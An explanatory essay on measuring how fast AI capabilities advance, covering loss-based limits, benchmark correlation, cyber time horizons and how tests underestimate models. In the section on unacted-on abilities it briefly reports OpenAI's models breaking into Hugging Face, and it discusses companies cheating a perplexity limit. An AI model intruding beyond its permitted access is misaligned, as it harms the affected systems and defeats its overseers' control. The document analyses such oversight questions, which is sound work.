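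After METR's report, the blogger nostalgebraist proposed a rival explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread started in 2024. The pace of improvement about doubled once at each company, in 2024 for OpenAI's models and in late 2025 for Anthropic's. Nobody credited coding agents for OpenAI's speedup. Perhaps Anthropic benefited from large-scale reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did.

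This seems to me a serious alternative because it explains both companies' records with one cause. If reinforcement learning caused the change, Anthropic's progress should settle at the new pace, as OpenAI's did after 2024, whereas it should keep accelerating if automation was the cause. It would take several more models to tell which is right.

That delay is a problem for any measure of pace. The table shows how long a doubling takes to become obvious, using Anthropic's example of a normal year of 9-fold progress.

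| Time since the pace doubled | Growth at the normal pace | Growth at the doubled pace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2-fold | 1.4-fold |
| 3 months | 1.7-fold | 3-fold |
| 6 months | 3-fold | 9-fold |
| 12 months | 9-fold | 81-fold |

After three months, a company could easily mistake the difference for the effect of one unusually large or successful training run. By the time the difference is clear, the models are far more capable. Anthropic's policy partly allows for this, because the company can declare the threshold crossed when it expects a doubling, before observing one, though it then has to rely on a forecast.

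### How well a model predicts text

In pretraining, the first stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge amount of text. Its loss is the average of -ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Better predictions mean a lower loss. Perplexity is *e* to the power of the loss, so "log-perplexity" is another name for the loss.

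In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published OpenAI's results and argued that developers should use perplexity to compare models and inform shared safety standards. He sees most other training methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from learning to predict. The table uses the post's figures as listed in overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The last column converts the loss into a typical probability for the correct token by raising *e* to the power of minus the loss, assuming that OpenAI used natural logarithms and averaged over tokens.

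| Model or range | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| Model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | about 50% |

These differences look small, and the numbers alone give no reason to expect new mathematics at 0.76. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss.

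METR's quick analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5, all measured on the same unseen portion of the company's own code. The fit excluded an unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. A fall from 0.76 to 0.69 would take more than three years at the earlier pace and about five months at the later one.

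The second line covers less than a year, so the exact ratio is uncertain. thezvi reports that the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might come from how OpenAI measured it, and that OpenAI acknowledges having little held-out data. thezvi doubts that this explains the result, but notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokenizer produces fewer, longer tokens, each is harder to predict, which could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the recent acceleration look larger than it was.

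Even so, the loss data help test nostalgebraist's explanation, because loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A later start with that method can't explain why OpenAI's pretraining improved faster in 2026. Anthropic's pretraining seems to have improved as well. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a large drop in loss for a model that Anthropic had built by November but not released. Reinforcement learning therefore probably doesn't explain all of the progress, though faster pretraining could still come from more computing power or better ideas from people.

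In the same report, Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 had used fewer than 10^26 calculations in training, often far fewer, and that people tend to overestimate the amount. This suggests that better methods were important, but it doesn't show how much AI contributed to them.

### What a limit on loss would miss

Pachocki also proposed "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would promise not to cross until they had made specific progress in understanding and monitoring AI. One possible condition for crossing them is having a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026) quotes a passage in which Pachocki expects new abilities in the 0.68–0.70 range and admits that "we may not be testing for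 them today".

The best argument for tracking loss is that dangerous-capability evaluations can find only the abilities someone has thought to test for, and a fall in loss can be a sign that a model may have gained others. But a fall in loss does not show whether those abilities are in hacking, biology or something else, so a company would still need tests to decide which safeguards to add.

Tracking loss can also miss major progress. GPT-4o and OpenAI's later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss, but *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives their capability scores as 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. thezvi points out that the loss of OpenAI's models hardly changed in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. Anyone who tracked only loss during those years would have missed the arrival of useful AI agents.

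Companies would also need a common way to measure it. Davidmanheim notes that Anthropic splits text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI does, which lowers its loss per token. For example, if a word is one token and a model gives it a 25% probability, the loss per token is 1.39. If another tokenizer splits the word into two tokens and the model gives each a 50% probability, the word's probability is still 25%, but the loss per token is 0.69. Dividing by characters or words instead of tokens would remove this distortion.

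In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) think a third party could fairly easily create a shared dataset for comparing companies. They worry more about cheating. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never outputs the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity, because it assigns zero probability to any word containing Z. Auditors would probably notice that, but might miss subtler tricks.

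Larsen and colleagues also expect companies to keep discovering better training methods while a limit is in force. If the limit ended or someone broke it, those methods could produce a sudden leap. Further reinforcement learning may be enough to turn an existing pretrained model into a superhuman AI researcher. They still support a limit, because it would slow progress and companies could add restrictions later.

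Anthropic was more cautious. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published the company's loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on it. According to Lorica, Anthropic warned that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to rely more on reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems.

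Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI R&D is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. These figures would help separate automation from other causes of faster progress. But AI's share of the work doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. In August, Claude was already writing most of Anthropic's merged code, while the company still believed AI had less than doubled the pace of its research.

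## Did earlier choices hide the capabilities that mattered

OpenAI's proposal to track loss relies on many of a model's abilities improving together. Scores on different tests do mostly rise together, so even when researchers tested language models on exams instead of hacking, rising exam scores were some evidence that hacking ability was rising too. But researchers can't work out from exam scores alone when a model will be able to break into a company's network, so they have to test hacking as well.

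### Scores on different benchmarks rise together

Epoch AI compared models' rankings on different benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73, where 1 means two benchmarks put the models in the same order. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same field, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different fields.

Researchers often summarize such patterns with principal component analysis. They make a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescale the columns so that scores on each benchmark vary by the same amount. Then they find the weighted sum of scores that varies most between models. This sum is the first principal component, and the share of the variance it explains measures how well a single number can replace the whole row. If each pair of ten benchmarks had a correlation of 0.73, the first component would explain (1 + 9 × 0.73)/10,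 or 76% of the variance, compared with 10% if the benchmarks were uncorrelated.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) applied this method to 77 models and eight benchmarks, covering areas including common sense, general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The first component, roughly an average of all the benchmarks, explained nearly 80% of the variance. The next two mostly reflected reasoning and programming, and the three together explained about 97%.

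More recent studies mostly agree. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) covers 156 models on ten benchmarks and attributes 75% of the variance in scores to one factor. *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks* (2026) puts the share at almost 70%. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, which uses benchmarks created since 2023, puts it at only about half.

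Ho and colleagues checked whether their single capability scale, the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index, could predict METR's time horizons. The scale explained 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the horizon, compared with a median of 62% for single benchmarks. For GPT-5, their formula gives a horizon of about three hours, while METR measured 2 hours 17 minutes.

*Safetywashing* (2024) finds that around half of AI safety benchmarks are also closely tied to general capability, so a company could present ordinary improvements in its models as safety progress. Measures of sycophancy and weaponization risk correlated negatively with general capability, which probably means that more capable models did worse on them. If so, rising exam scores were already a sign that models were learning more about weapons.

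### Why the shared factor may not last

Part of the correlation comes from comparing very different models. GPT-2 is worse than a 2025 model at almost everything, so scores on any two benchmarks that include both will tend to correlate. Epoch AI warns that benchmarks covering models with a wide range of release dates show higher correlations for this reason. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* concludes that the dominant factor in its data is largely a proxy for model size.

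Epoch AI considers two explanations for the shared factor. Models may have one underlying ability that makes them better at everything, or they may have many separate abilities that all improve because companies work on all of them. AlphaGo's ability was clearly separate, since the program could only play Go. The Claude models provide a little evidence that language models' abilities are partly separate too. They did unusually well at working as agents but worse at vision and mathematics, which matches Anthropic's priorities.

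If companies have to work on each ability separately, a change in their priorities could break an old correlation between abilities. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) reports a possible early sign of this. On four benchmarks, the first component explained 92% of the variance among models from 2023 and early 2024, but only 64% after reasoning models arrived. The second figure comes from only four models, so it is weak evidence of a real change.

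### What a general score leaves out

Ruan and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that the choice of test matters little. Using only models weaker than GPT-3.5, they accurately predicted how GPT-4 would do on tests of AI agents from its scores on simpler benchmarks. Their equation was

log-odds of an error = β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α

Here the *S* values are a model's scores on the three components, and the β values and α describe the agent test. The researchers could estimate β and α only because someone had already built the agent test and run it on weaker models. In 2020, no amount of exam data would have provided β and α for a hacking test. A shared factor therefore makes a few tests of a dangerous ability much more useful, but those tests are still needed.

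A strong correlation between two abilities also doesn't show how good models are at either one. Epoch AI calls a value on its index "an abstract number" that needs converting into results on particular benchmarks. Two abilities can improve in perfect correlation while models remain much worse at one than the other, and that gap may determine whether a crime is feasible this year or next.

All current models may also share a weakness, which principal component analysis would miss because it measures only how models differ. *Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) estimates eight abilities for each of several AI systems and finds that their profiles have much the same shape. Language, factual memory and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, and planning actions was among the weakest. A long cyberattack needs planning, while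 a persuasive conversation depends more on language and social skill. An average of all eight abilities would therefore overstate the danger of the attack and understate the danger of the conversation.

Other recent results are just as uneven. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) reports that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks, while scores for software agents are rising sharply. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes models struggling to learn from experience in a complex board game. Separate indexes for each field help compare models. Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) finds that this unusual pattern has lasted through most generations of Claude. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that these indexes can't show whether one field is improving faster than another, because the method puts every field on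 the same scale as the general index.

### Hacking ability measured back to GPT-2

Time horizons can show how good older models were at hacking. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to 552 tasks from five benchmarks. The tasks would take an expert from half a second to 25 hours. More than half were short exercises in writing computer commands, and the rest were capture-the-flag puzzles. The best models of mid-2025 had a 50% horizon of six minutes, and the horizon had doubled about every five months.

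METR's horizon for software tasks was then about ten times as long as the one for hacking. At a doubling every five months, a tenfold gap takes about 17 months to close, so judging hacking by the software horizon would have put AI's hacking ability well over a year ahead of where it was. Part of the gap may come from how task times were set, because Peters based many of them on the fastest teams in elite contests, whereas METR timed ordinary professionals.

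The results for the oldest models are rough. Peters, a software engineer who did the study as a hobby, tested GPT-2 and GPT-3 only on the command exercises and assumed they would fail every puzzle. This is probably right, but it makes the models' horizons depend on whether they could produce a short command. Peters also estimated how long most tasks take humans, with help from an AI model, and let each model try each task only once.

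A larger study by Lyptus Research used 291 tasks and ten professional security experts. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that the time horizon rose from 30 seconds for GPT-2 to about three hours for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex. It doubled every 9.8 months on average from 2019, and every 5.7 months from 2024.

Judging by these figures, an earlier test would have shown that hacking ability was growing, but not that it was about to grow much faster. If the horizon grew at the faster pace to reach three hours in early 2026, it was about ten minutes in early 2024. It had grown from 30 seconds over the previous five years, doubling about every 14 months. A forecaster who extended that slower pace would have expected three-hour tasks around 2029, three years too late.

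An independent result fits this estimate. Stanford CRFM's *Cybench* (2024) found that the best agents could solve only puzzles that had taken human teams up to 11 minutes, while the hardest puzzle had taken almost 25 hours. General-purpose models were therefore very unlikely to be able to carry out long attacks by themselves then, and better tests would not have revealed such an ability.

The later acceleration surprised even specialists. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that models' time horizons on cyber tasks were doubling every 8 months, and in February 2026 that they were doubling every 4.7 months. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends. AISI had only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt, so AISI could not measure that model's horizon well.

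### Better tools and more computing can change the answer

A test can measure the right ability and still underestimate it if the testers don't elicit the model's best performance. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) reviewed techniques applied to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to use a web browser or having it choose the best of several answers. For each technique, the paper estimated how much more training compute would have produced the same improvement on a benchmark. Most were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase, and some to more than a 20-fold increase. Fine-tuning a model to use them typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

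A single technique worth a 20-fold increase could exceed the sixfold margin in Anthropic's 2023 policy without a new large training run. The policy's tests, run every three months, might not catch this in time, because anyone with access to a model could find a new technique between tests. However, the techniques in the review helped with different tasks, so a large gain on one benchmark does not necessarily mean a large gain in a dangerous ability.

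Test results also depend on how much computing power a model can use on each task. The Decoder reports that in the Lyptus study, GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours with a budget of two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million. If horizons double every 5.7 months, that difference equals about ten months of progress. A company that tested with the smaller budget would have underestimated what the model could do for an attacker willing to pay for the larger one.

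AISI found a similar effect on its simulated networks. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of a limit. The person running the model needed no special skill to get this improvement. Newer models made a bigger difference. With 10 million tokens, GPT-4o completed an average of 1.7 steps of the attack on a company network in August 2024, and Opus 4.6 completed 9.8 in February 2026.

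AISI keeps a low limit of 2.5 million tokens in its horizon tests so that it can compare models over time. It acknowledges that this understates what the models can do, but without the limit they succeed so often that it can't calculate a horizon. The limit is reasonable for measuring a trend, but anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release needs to know what it can do without the limit.

People using the models also benefit from better tools. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes contest puzzles that were very hard for both novices and technical people in 2025, even with eight hours and the best chatbots available that August. People without security expertise can now solve all of them using agent software such as Claude Code. This comparison can't separate the effects of the software and newer models, but it shows how badly a test of chatbots can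 underestimate what novices will soon be able to do.

### What happened with each ability

An ability can catch people unprepared for four reasons. Models may not have had it until then, they may have had it without anyone measuring it, people may have measured it but underrated it, or people may have measured it well but failed to act. The table applies these explanations to four abilities of general-purpose language models. The dates are approximate, and some entries are matters of judgment.

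| | Not yet present | Present but unmeasured | Measured but underrated | Measured and not acted on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Before 2020 | Simple programs, 2020–21 | GPT-3's score of zero, 2021 | No clear case |
| Autonomy | Realistic long tasks, before 2023 | Very short steps, 2019–22 | Partial success, 2023–24 | Long-range autonomy, 2026 (disputed) |
| Hacking | Long attacks, before 2025 | Short commands, 2019–22; perhaps finding flaws, until 2026 | Low budgets and short tasks, 2024–26 | Extra safeguards, February 2026 (disputed) |
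| AI research | Useful independent work, before 2023 | No clear case | Possibly since 2025 | Too uncertain to say |

The evidence is clearest for coding. The 2016 survey had listed programming tasks, but people did not expect a model trained on ordinary text to learn to program. HumanEval came out about a year after GPT-3 and was too hard to measure GPT-3's coding ability, but this hid little danger because GPT-3 could write only simple programs. HumanEval was also a useful proxy for performance on agent tests, which Ruan and colleagues found depended mainly on programming ability. Coding scores would therefore have given better early evidence of autonomy than general exams.

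Benchmarks did not measure autonomy until 2023. METR's time horizons for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are only a few seconds, so it is fairly certain that the omission hid an early trend and not an existing danger. From 2023, the range of the tests became a bigger problem. GPT-4o scored zero on complete replication tasks, and anyone who looked only at that score would have underrated the model.

Long-range autonomy at OpenAI is the best candidate for an ability that a company knew about and did not act on. OpenAI had no threshold for it when its models broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI may have underrated the ability instead of ignoring it, since it had denied in February that GPT-5.3-Codex had shown long-range autonomy. Either way, a threshold with a specific test would have made the mistake easier to notice.

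All three faults of a list affected the tracking of hacking. The 2016 survey left hacking out, although the horizons for older models suggest that the omission hid only modest skills. Later benchmarks had the wrong range. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* notes that they mostly consisted of short tasks, which are weak evidence of whether a model can sustain an attack.

By spring 2026, many of the same benchmarks had become too easy to show differences between the best models. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described GPT-5.5 as nearly as good as Mythos Preview, partly because GPT-5.5 had completed AISI's simulated attack in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in three. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) explains that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview and others nearly saturated benchmarks. After adding harder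 tests, Epoch AI estimated that the released version of Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months).

Those benchmarks also measured part of the danger poorly. Most tested whether a model could exploit a flaw, and Epoch AI found no unsaturated benchmark for finding flaws in source code. Models before Mythos Preview may already have been very good at finding them. The maintainers of curl, a widely checked piece of software, had already used several AI scanners when they tried Mythos Preview, which found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. AISLE, a security startup, also said that some small open models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, though recognizing a known flaw may be easier than finding it unaided.

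Counts of newly reported flaws don't establish when this ability appeared. In a group of 21 organizations, reports of serious flaws exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April 2026 and by 262% in May, just after the organizations got access to Mythos Preview. But Anthropic was offering up to $100 million in usage credits, so the organizations may have just searched much harder. The evidence supports only moderate confidence that an important hacking skill went unmeasured before 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI did measure the ability to build attacks, and they restricted Mythos Preview and Astra because of it.

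The answer is least certain for AI research. The 2016 survey had no early milestones for it, but this probably hid little, because models before 2023 were almost certainly unable to do useful research alone. Since 2024, researchers have measured models' ability to do research mostly with tasks that a program can score. High scores on those tasks could make models look closer to automating research than they are, because research also needs judgment.

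The same scores could also lead people to underrate the ability. AI might greatly speed up research without taking over the parts that need judgment, and saturated tests would not show that speedup. Until someone firmly establishes how much AI has contributed to the faster pace of progress, no one can reliably tell whether companies have reached a dangerous level of this ability and are failing to act on it, or have not reached it.
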